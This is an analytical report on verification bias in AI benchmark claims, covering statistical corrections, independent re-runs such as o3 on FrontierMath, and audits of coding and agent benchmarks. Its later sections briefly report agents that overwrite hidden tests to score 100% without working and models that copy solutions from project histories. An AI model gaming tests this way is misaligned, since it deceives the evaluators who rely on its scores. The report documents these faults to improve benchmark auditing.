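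The record is still accurate for each group separately. De Groot and colleagues point out that if the first test's result alone determines who gets the reference standard, the study still gives the correct share of ill patients among those who tested positive. Likewise, the record correctly shows that 80% of the claims that are cheap to check are true, as are 50% of those that are expensive to check.

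In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method that uses this fact to remove the bias. It assumes that unverified patients have the same rate of disease as verified patients with the same test result. Applied to the claims, the method estimates that 8 of the 10 unchecked claims that are cheap to check are true (80%), as are 45 of the 90 unchecked claims that are costly to check (50%). Adding these to the 77 confirmed claims gives 130 true claims, or 65% of the total.

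Weighting gives the same answer. If testers check one costly claim in ten, each check stands for ten claims, so it gets a weight of 10. A cheap claim has a 90% chance of a check, so it gets a weight of 1/0.9. The estimated number of true claims is

72 × (1/0.9) + 5 × (1/0.1) = 80 + 50 = 130

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. *Quantifying and reducing statistical uncertainty in sample-based health program costing studies* describes its use in Honduras, where researchers sampled eight of 20 regions and weighted the figures from those eight to estimate the total for all 20.

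A weight of 10 also magnifies the effect of chance. If six of the ten costly checks had confirmed the claim instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 70%. The corrected figure has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, more than the 12-point bias that the correction removes. Correcting is still worthwhile, since the raw figure would be about 12 points too high nearly every time, but ten checks are weak evidence about a hundred claims. Medical researchers face the same problem. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that the corrections perform poorly when a study includes few ill patients whom the first test missed.

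Giving everyone some kind of check doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a study of an arm-stretching test for broken elbows, patients with a positive result were to get an X-ray, while those with a negative result were to get a follow-up phone call. The researchers treated the two checks as equivalent. But 181 patients with negative results also had X-rays, which let de Groot and colleagues estimate what X-rays for everyone would have shown. They estimated that a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported and missed the target of being right at least 97% of the time.

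Testers of AI systems face the same temptation to use a cheaper check when the proper one costs too much. The cheaper version of PaperBench, which doesn't run the agent's code, gave o1 a far higher score than the full test did. If testers used checks like that for claims that are expensive to verify and strict checks for claims that are cheap to verify, the record would cover both kinds but still be wrong about the expensive ones.

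### What the correction assumes

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the missing data. His theory distinguishes three situations, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains with a weighing scale. If the battery dies, the lost readings are "missing completely at random", and the rest are a fair sample. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, the readings are "missing at random" as long as somebody recorded the surface and failures are random among weighings on the same surface. If the scale fails more often for heavy objects, the readings are "missing not at random", and the weights that would reveal the problem are the ones most likely to be missing.

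If testers chose claims by lot, checks would be missing completely at random, and the record would need no correction. In the 200-claim example, checks are missing at random, because only price affects a claim's chance of being checked. Reweighting works in that case if the reader knows every claim's price group, along with anything else that influenced the testers and is related to truth. Testers must also have checked at least some claims in every group. If they had checked no costly claims, the reader could not estimate the truth rate for that group, and the overall rate could be anything from 40% to 90%.

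Reweighting fails when the costly claims that testers check differ from the ones they don't. A developer might give outsiders access only when it is confident of the result. If only 30% of the 90 unchecked costly claims are true, that makes 27 true claims instead of 45, and the real overall figure is 56%. The 100 checks and their results are unchanged, so reweighting still gives 65%.

The record would not reveal the mistake. De Groot and colleagues make this point about medical studies, where researchers can't use the data to test whether unrecorded reasons influenced who got the reference standard, because those reasons are not in the data. Machine-learning researchers call this problem selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites earlier work in which evaluating a medical model only on patients with known outcomes gave a substantially wrong estimate of its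 performance on the patients it was meant for.

### What the data show without the assumption

Economists have a method that assumes nothing about the missing cases. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, applied it to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 homeless men in December 1985 and tried to find them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 now had a home. Anywhere from none to all of the other 42 might also have found homes, so the share of men who had done so was between 20% (21 of 106) and 59% (63 of 106).

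For claims, let c be the share that testers have checked and t the truth rate among those. The real truth rate must lie between

c × t and c × t + (1 − c)

The lower end treats every unchecked claim as false, and the upper end treats every one as true. In the example, c is 0.5 and t is 0.77, so the real figure could be anywhere from 38.5% to 88.5%. Trusting the 80% rate for claims that are cheap to check, and dropping the assumption only for costly ones, gives a range of 42.5% to 87.5%, which is only slightly narrower.

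Even the wider range rules out some views, such as that nine in ten claims are true. The range is always as wide as the share of claims left unchecked, whatever the checks find, so each new check in the example narrows it by half a point. Narrowing it to 10 points would take 80 more checks, at least 70 of them on claims that are costly to check, because only 10 of the cheap ones remain unchecked.

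An assumption about the direction of the bias can narrow the range without any new checks. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used one early in the pandemic. By 6 April 2020 Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its people, so the test results alone put almost no limits on the possible infection rate. Because the testing rules favoured people who had symptoms or had been near someone infected, Manski and Molinari assumed that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested ones. Together with limits on how often the test missed an infection, this put the rate between 0.1% and 51.7%. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) also made assumptions about direction but treated the test's errors differently, which gave considerably more informative ranges. These were narrow enough to show quite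 early that the virus was deadlier than flu.

The equivalent assumption for the 200 claims is that, at any given price, unchecked claims are true no more often than checked ones. This narrows the range to 38.5% to 65%. The opposite assumption, that unchecked claims are true at least as often, gives 65% to 88.5%. The record is consistent with both assumptions, so the reader needs other evidence about how testers choose which claims to check.

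### More claims on the same budget

Coverage also falls when the number of claims grows faster than the money and people available to check them. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines "verification pressure" as the number of new claims per period, multiplied by the cost of checking one and divided by the checking capacity. If the pressure is above 1, reviewers can't keep up, and the chance that they check any given claim is 1 divided by the pressure.

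This rule assumes that reviewers pick claims at random. In the example, suppose a cheap check costs 1 unit and a costly one 10. Checking all 200 claims would cost 1,100 units, and the testers have spent 190, so the pressure is about 5.8 and each claim has about a 17% chance of being checked. If the testers picked at random, they would check only about 35 claims instead of 100, but the truth rate they found would be right on average.

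When testers check the cheap claims first, their record becomes more biased as the number of claims grows. If the number of claims doubles to 200 of each kind and the budget stays at 190 units, testers who still check 90% of the cheap claims spend 180 units on them, leaving 10 units for one costly check. About 80% of the checked claims are then true, compared with 65% of all claims, so the error has grown from 12 percentage points to 15.

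A growing number of claims causes a different problem when readers want to know whether a whole document is reliable. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a document with n claims, of which a reviewer checks b at random. The document is either entirely correct or contains f false claims, and it passes if the reviewer finds none of them. The chance q that a faulty document passes is the number of ways to choose b claims from the n − f true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose b claims from all n. If p is the chance that the document is correct before the check, then after a pass that chance becomes

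p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

In this example, a document is equally likely to be correct or faulty, and a faulty one contains two false claims. If the document has 10 claims and the reviewer checks 5, a faulty one passes 22% of the time, so a pass raises the chance that the document is correct from 50% to 82%. With 80 claims and the same 5 checks, a faulty document passes 88% of the time, and a pass raises the chance to only 53%. To be at least 80% sure after a pass, the reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. To be at least 90% sure, the reviewer has to check 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80.

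These figures assume that faulty documents have two false claims whatever their length. Bańka and Chudziak also tried a version in which a fifth of the claims in a faulty document are false. Five checks then gave 82% confidence for a document with 10 claims and still gave 76% for one with 80. By their formula, six checks are enough for 80% confidence in the longer document, compared with 40 when it has only two errors. The harsher result therefore applies to long documents that a single error can ruin, such as mathematical proofs. If longer documents contain more errors, a fixed number of checks is much more effective.

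They also simulated the checks with real claims from two fact-checking datasets, and the results closely matched the formula. The match is limited evidence that the formula holds in practice, because they built the documents to fit the model and used the known answers as a perfect reviewer. Real reviewers make mistakes, and they don't pick claims at random. If they check the claims that are easy to verify and the errors are mostly in the hard ones, passing the check is even weaker evidence that a document is accurate than the formula implies.

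### If testers look for doubtful claims

Testers may also look for claims that seem wrong, which would make the record too pessimistic. In Isager's survey, three-quarters of the reports that gave a reason mentioned doubt about the original finding, so scientists who repeat experiments do seem to choose doubtful findings. The covid figures had a similar pessimistic bias. In March 2020 the head of the World Health Organization said that about 3.4% of reported cases had died, but Manski and Molinari argue that the true death rate was probably lower because many people with mild infections never got a test.

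If testers in the 200-claim example instead checked 90 claims that are costly to verify and 10 that are cheap, they would confirm 45 of the costly claims and 8 of the cheap ones. The confirmation rate would be 53%, which is 12 points below the share of all 200 claims that are true, instead of 12 points above it.

A costly claim would have to be much more uncertain than a cheap one to make up for the difference in price. In the V × U formula, the costly claims have even odds of being true, so their U is 1. The cheap claims are 80% likely to be true, so their U is 0.4 if uncertainty falls linearly from even odds to certainty (Isager and colleagues leave the exact shape open). If the stakes are equal, checking a costly claim is better value only if it costs less than 2.5 times as much as checking a cheap one. A run of PaperBench costs about 13 times as much as Vals AI's run of SWE-bench Verified.

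Doubt may matter more when testers choose between claims that cost about the same to check. Suppose testers still check 90 cheap claims and 10 costly ones, but pick the costly claims that look most suspicious, and only two of those turn out to be true. The record would then show 74% of checked claims to be true, which is still too high because most of the checks are of cheap claims. Even if testers caught every false cheap claim and all ten costly claims they checked were false, the record would show 70%.

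Reweighting increases the error here. It treats the ten suspicious claims as typical of all costly claims, so it estimates that only 20% of costly claims are true and arrives at an overall figure of 50%. That is 15 points too low, while the uncorrected record was only 9 points too high. A reader who knows that testers chose doubtful claims can treat 50% as a minimum instead of an estimate, and the same reasoning puts the maximum at 87%. Manski and Molinari could justify such an assumption because health authorities had rules about who qualified for a test. For AI claims, the justification has to come from evidence about which claims testers pick.

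## Which published scores are repeated by someone else

Finding out whether testers check claims more often when checking is cheap requires a list of published scores that records who reported each one. The largest such list is the corpus Reuel and colleagues built for *Evaluation Cards*. In June 2026 it held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

### What the largest survey counted

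The results come from a public repository called Every Eval Ever. Testers can add results directly, and programs collect others from leaderboards and from the output of common testing software. Reuel and colleagues matched different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and used the repository's labels to separate developers' results from outsiders'. They found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark.

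Many of the single reports come from outsiders who ran a model on a benchmark for which its developer never published a score, so that figure doesn't measure the share of company claims that nobody has checked. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, 383 of the 401 models have only third-party results. The corpus has a developer's score for the other 18, and outsiders have also reported scores for 12 of those (67%). Eighteen models are a tiny sample, though, and multiple-choice tests like MMLU-Pro are among the cheapest to repeat.

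The corpus also misses some re-runs. It lists GPT-5's result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as reported only by the developer. Yet Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 outside runs of GPT-5 on that benchmark. If testers seldom share the output of repeated runs, as Hugging Face argues, no repository could count them all. The corpus may also count copied scores as repeats, because one contributor, LLM Stats, compiles scores from other leaderboards. Reuel and colleagues warn that their corpus is not a census and contains too many English-language tests and leading models.

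They also measured how often scores from different parties agree, counting two scores as divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the scale (5 points on a 100-point test). Of the pairs with several reporters, 7.2% diverged. Of 181 groups of scores in which several organisations reported the same metric, 94 (51.9%) diverged.

These figures have different denominators. About 900 pairs have several reporters, and scores disagree for 7.2% of them, or about 65. But two organisations often report different metrics, or results on different parts of a benchmark, which can't be compared directly. The 181 comparable groups can cover at most 181 pairs, so more than 700 pairs apparently had no comparable scores, yet they are counted as agreeing in the 7.2% figure. Among pairs with comparable scores, the rate of disagreement must be at least 65 in 181, or 36%.

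Even the higher figure is weak evidence that developers exaggerate. Both scores in a group may come from outsiders, and chance alone can produce a 5-point gap on a short test. Sometimes the testers may not have run the same model. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and the testing group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes. Epoch AI found much closer agreement on GPQA Diamond because it compared its own runs with developers' scores on one simple test, while the corpus mostly groups results that nobody had meant to compare.

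Results that only the developer has reported are most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%), followed by general benchmarks (12.5%), and rarest for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Agent tests are expensive, so this pattern is consistent with outsiders choosing which scores to repeat by cost. But a low percentage can mean either that outsiders repeat most of the developers' scores or that developers publish few scores, and the second may explain much of the safety figure. The categories are also rough, because an AI model assigned them from the benchmarks' names alone. It first filed JudgeBench, a test of AI graders, under law, and the researchers corrected 17 such errors.

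### Scores copied from other reports

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines a random sample of 40 technical reports by developers on their own open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Eight of the reports include a third-party evaluation. Developers re-ran the comparison models under a single set-up in eight reports, and copied some or all of those models' scores from other reports in 22.

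Copying makes a score look better supported than it is. A number that appears in five reports may come from a single run, and in that case the five reports provide no more evidence than one. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that AI companies, too, usually take their rivals' scores from published leaderboards.

AI companies sometimes test their rivals' models, and they could be good testers because they have the money and a reason to look for faults. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran Anthropic's models itself on a health benchmark, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI later raised the scores it had published for two of those models by between one and two points, which reduced its own model's lead.

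Only four of the 40 reports mention more than one training run or give the spread between runs, and none of the 26 from 2024 onwards does. Training the same design twice produces two slightly different models, so a small lead over a rival may be luck. Checking would mean paying to train the model again, which costs far more than repeating the test. Türkoğlu doesn't expect every developer to do this and asks only that they disclose when a result comes from one run.

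Two language models coded the reports separately, and a third settled their disagreements. A program confirmed that each quotation they relied on was in the report, but no human has checked the coding. The sample also leaves out models whose documentation links to no paper, which are probably the least tested. But the figure of eight in 40 counts only outside checks made by the time of the report. Outsiders can test an open-weight model long after that, so the figure probably understates how many models ever get an outside check.

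### A re-run from start to finish: o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known re-run of a company's score involved a model and a version of the test that are both now out of date. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model and announced that it had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark Epoch AI had created with mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had solved less than 2%.

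Outsiders couldn't repeat the FrontierMath test because OpenAI hadn't released o3. In January 2025 many people learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that the company had commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI had seen many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems, and Epoch AI kept a separate set private so that it could test models independently.

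OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates the publication of Epoch AI's own result to 18 April. Epoch's score was about 10%, which was about 15 points below OpenAI's. Chance can't explain a gap that large, because by the standard error formula, two runs on tests of this size would usually differ by less than about 7 points if the model's true ability were the same.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for OpenAI's higher score. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, allowed the model more computing per problem, or run it on different problems. OpenAI's version of the test had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290. The choice of problems probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, and if the larger set had included all 180, those 45 alone would have given a score of 15.5%.

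The two testers had also run different models. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the early version of o3 on its own reasoning benchmark. The foundation said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every version on sale used less computing than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the released o3 also scored much lower than the early version when ARC Prize tested it. Because the score dropped similarly on an unrelated test, the change of model is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, which matched what Epoch AI later found.

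Epoch AI's 10% therefore neither confirms nor refutes the December claim, which will probably stay unresolved because outsiders never got the early model. The re-run did correct the impression that customers would soon be able to buy a model that solved a quarter of FrontierMath, though AI reached that level soon afterwards. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the same 290 problems in Epoch AI's tests, although with a text limit ten times o3's.

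### How such scores are checked now

Epoch AI now runs FrontierMath on new models itself and publishes the instructions and limits it gives the model, along with its code. It also looks for signs that OpenAI benefits from having seen some of the problems. On the original version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. If seeing the problems had inflated the score, the first figure should have been higher. The difference could be chance, but an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in two runs, five of them from the withheld 20.

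In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath with corrected problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in its Tier 4, or 97.6%, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Adamczewski and Bloom have since built a test from 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 (*FrontierMath Erdős*). They ran five AI systems on it with the same budget of $300 per problem, and Astra scored 3%. Because all the systems worked under the same conditions, readers can compare the results without reconciling different companies' set-ups.

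The ARC Prize Foundation deals with disputes over scaffolds by publishing two scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar games when it used a simple scaffold that is the same for every developer's model. It scored 99.9% with a scaffold that lets it keep its earlier reasoning, as OpenAI designed it to do. OpenAI's launch page gives only the higher score, which ARC Prize's second result confirms by this report's definition. The difference between ARC Prize's two results shows how much the score depends on the scaffold, which outsiders could only guess for o3.

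### Who repeats tests, and who pays

Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Vals AI run their own tests on new models, and ARC Prize runs its own benchmarks. Companies follow the results. For example, OpenAI's launch page for Astra includes Artificial Analysis's overall index, on which Astra scored 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that people underestimate how hard this independent work is.

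Government institutes also test models, but they usually ask different questions. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Hugging Face mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute has run agents for millions of steps to study how extra computing affects them. Such work adds to public knowledge of the models but doesn't necessarily repeat a developer's published score.

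Some of the money comes from the companies whose models are being tested. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and xAI paid Epoch AI to test its model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI says it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes results whatever they are. Grok 4 scored 2% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, so the payment evidently didn't buy a flattering result. Such payments can still affect which models get tested, because a developer that expects a good score has more reason to pay for a test.

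The main academic effort is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues. According to Princeton University's *HAL*, the project is funded by two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and by programmes at Princeton. OpenAI and Google donated credits for running their models. The project has stopped adding new models so that it can study agent reliability. It had not resumed by mid-November 2026, when its website still showed the notice of the pause and the same total of 26,597 rollouts as in April. The top models in its rankings all date from 2025. For current models, the public has therefore lost an independent source of agent results with complete logs.

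### Is cost the reason?

Cost explains part of this pattern. Agent tests are expensive, and their scores are the ones that most often come only from the developer. The leaderboard's pause also fits this explanation, because a group with a fixed budget can test many models once or a few models many times, and its researchers chose repeated tests to measure reliability. Some expensive checks still happen. ARC Prize lists twelve runs of Astra, at six levels of effort with two scaffolds, at a combined price of about $358,500. But ARC-AGI-3 is a famous benchmark and Astra's result was a milestone. A less prominent claim would be unlikely to attract a check at that price.

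Lack of access explains the o3 case better than money does. Outsiders waited four months for a chance to test the model, then Epoch AI published a result two days after the release. Nothing suggests that the test had become cheaper. Outsiders can't check many other scores because the tests are private. Of the 40 rows of results on OpenAI's launch page for Astra, nine come from tests that OpenAI describes as internal, including its test of how often the model makes things up. Access is part of the cost of verification, so these cases fit the broader idea that costly claims go unchecked, but a larger budget for outside testers wouldn't help with them.

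Developers also replace models quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's newest model in early September 2026, and by November Fable 5.2 had replaced it. A careful re-run that takes two months may therefore describe a model that few people still care about, and a hurried one can be wrong. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 soon after its release, eight of the 48 Tier 4 problems ran into connection errors, and most such failures counted as wrong answers. It had similar trouble with Gemini 3 Pro, when three of the 48 problems failed even after at least ten retries each. Delays in checking matter more when models are replaced quickly, and this affects slow agent tests more than quick multiple-choice ones.

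Agent benchmarks are newer than most others, which might also explain why fewer people have repeated the scores. The 15.1% figure can't separate the effect of age from that of price. Newness alone seems a poor explanation, because people who create a public benchmark usually run it on the leading models themselves, as Adamczewski and Bloom did, so it has third-party results from the start. A test that a company builds for its own use has no outside creator to run it, so access is again the obstacle.

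Finally, customers may check claims privately and see no need for a public re-run. OpenAI's launch page quotes several customers that tried Astra early. The trading firm Jane Street ran it on internal coding benchmarks, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, tested it on complex legal tasks. For a buyer, a trial on its own work is probably more useful than a repeated benchmark score. But the public sees only the quotations OpenAI chose to print, which are all favourable and nearly all without numbers, so these trials add little to coverage. They also don't seem to replace public testing. Customers can test coding more easily than any other capability, yet Vals AI, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis all publish coding results.

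## Benchmark audits: cheap scoring and costly checks of the test itself

Re-running a benchmark repeats its faults, so finding them takes an audit, which is far more work than scoring one more model. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, explains in its *Research Update* (2025) that automatic scoring is easy because the tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human review. But no error message appears when an answer key is wrong or a hidden test requires something the task never mentions. An expert has to read the task, the tests and the official solution, then work out whether a good answer could fail or a bad one could pass.

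Developers therefore report new scores with every release, while the test itself may go unchecked for a year or more. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark on which OpenAI claimed 80.0% for GPT-5.2.

### SWE-bench Verified from release to withdrawal

SWE-bench Verified itself came from an audit. The original SWE-bench took its tasks and hidden tests from the history of open-source projects, and by 2024 OpenAI suspected that some of the tasks were impossible. In one example OpenAI gives, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a bug report describes a function that ignores a setting called `copy`. To pass, a model had to make the program print a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model was not given.

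The developers who screened the tasks rated each one from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. A task was removed if any of its three reviewers gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. They flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI released the screened benchmark in August 2024, and GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, up from 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed many impossible ones.

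*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the benchmark became a regular part of product launches and sales presentations over the next eighteen months. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI's engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed.

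In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a detail of the human programmers' solution, such as a function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. One of these tasks comes from SymPy, a mathematics library whose programmers had fixed three bugs in a single change. The description mentions only one of the bugs, but the tests check for all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

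OpenAI searched for leaks separately, with much less human work. It had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for 15 turns, while another AI model judged how much they knew. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact fix for one task when given only the task's identification number. The search could cover all 500 tasks because people read only the strongest examples.

At least six engineers reviewed the tests for each of 138 tasks, for a total of at least 828 reviews. OpenAI doesn't say what the reviews cost. If each took half an hour at $60 an hour, 828 reviews would cost about $25,000, enough to run the benchmark 34 times at the price Vals AI paid.

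The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, because a leaked benchmark can make OpenAI's rivals look better than they are. Such a motive wouldn't make the faults less real, and anyone can check the examples OpenAI printed. But Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check the 59.4% figure.

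### What an audit of failures misses

The engineers reviewed only 27.6% of the benchmark, choosing tasks that a model kept failing. The audit was therefore good at finding tests that lower scores by rejecting correct solutions. It had almost no way to find tests that raise scores by accepting wrong solutions, because models pass those tasks and nobody reviews them. Medical studies have the same problem when only patients with a positive test result get the definitive examination.

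Both rated questions in the 2024 screening were also about faults that make good solutions fail. Reviewers who noticed that a test was too easy to satisfy could report it only in an open comment field.

Other researchers have looked for faults that raise scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that agents could pass 26 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%) with incorrect code.

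A made-up example shows why both kinds of fault matter. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, and auditors who read the 100 failures find that 60 were unfair. Excluding those 60 raises the score from 80% to 91% (400 of 440). If 26 of the passes were also wrong, the correct score is 85% (374 of 440). The auditors' score is six points too high because they read only the failures, even though they judged each of those correctly.

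In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also adopted it for its public dashboard. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* calls it a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

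This time an automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, and a separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. The engineers' most common complaint was tests that check too little, which raise scores. They found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in 4.1%. AI review makes audits cheaper, but here it found fewer than half as many of these faults. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

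The engineers may also have counted too many tasks as broken. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but there were only 482 that the engineers did not list as broken, so it must have passed at least 105 that they did. Lenient tests could account for about 69 of those. The model must have passed the other 36 or more despite tests or instructions that the engineers thought unfair. It may have seen the solutions in training or guessed what the tests required.

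An audit of failures would also miss cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

METR instead examined solutions that passed. Maintainers decide which proposed changes, called pull requests or PRs, go into an open-source project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. The study follows up METR's 2025 comparison, which covered only 18 tasks and used METR's own staff as reviewers.

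Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier. It didn't tell them who had written each change. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure, so that 34% counts as 50%. The models' acceptance rate was on average 24 points below their benchmark score after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

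Some of those changes worked. The maintainers rejected many of them for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the benchmark wasn't designed to test. They rejected others because the code didn't fix the bug or broke something else, so the benchmark had wrongly counted those as successes. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

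The maintainers also read 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution to only one of those tasks. This can still be consistent with OpenAI's finding that most of the tasks models kept failing had unfair tests. METR hadn't picked these changes at random, and many failed attempts by older models were probably wrong and would have failed fair tests too.

### An agent that does nothing

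Some serious faults take little effort to find. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that does nothing on τ-bench, the customer-service test. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks that the do-nothing agent passed, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the scoring program checks that the booking records are unchanged at the end, so an agent that never replies also passes.

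This check needs no AI model and hardly any expert time, so cost alone can't explain why the fault lasted until then. The researchers have since released a patch, according to UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*.

The benchmark's other faults took more reading to find. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as ambiguous descriptions or answer keys that contradict the airline's rules. The best agent scored 58.8% on all 50 tasks. On the 26 sound tasks, listed in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the best score was 83.1%. If both pages use the same runs, the agent that scored 83.1% passed at most about a third of the faulty tasks. The original benchmark therefore scored good agents too low and a useless one far too high, which understated the gap between them.

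Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks. Seven had tasks that were impossible or that an agent could pass without the skill being tested, and seven had unreliable scoring. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the hidden tests and score 100% without doing any work. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

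### Cybersecurity scores that depend on the software

A benchmark can also go wrong between the model's answer and the final score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They traced every step, from how the question is worded to how the results are averaged, and found 15 recurring kinds of fault.

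One benchmark stopped recording a model's output at the first line break. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 starts a new line while it is still reasoning, so the benchmark cut it off before it answered. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total, so Google's Gemma-4 scored 100% with two correct answers and 998 unreadable ones.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a multiple-choice test because the benchmark's limit on answer length was lower than the service running the model would accept. It scored 81.4% after the fix. A score that low is obviously wrong, but smaller errors are harder to notice. Using different rules to extract a model's answer changed one model's score by 79.7 points, while the median change among the affected models was 1.3 points.

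Berriche and colleagues also looked for wrong answer keys by flagging questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker with access to a search engine examined 998 of these questions and confirmed errors in only 238, about a quarter. Like OpenAI's first audit, this method misses an error when most models give the same wrong answer as the key, and those models get credit for the mistake.

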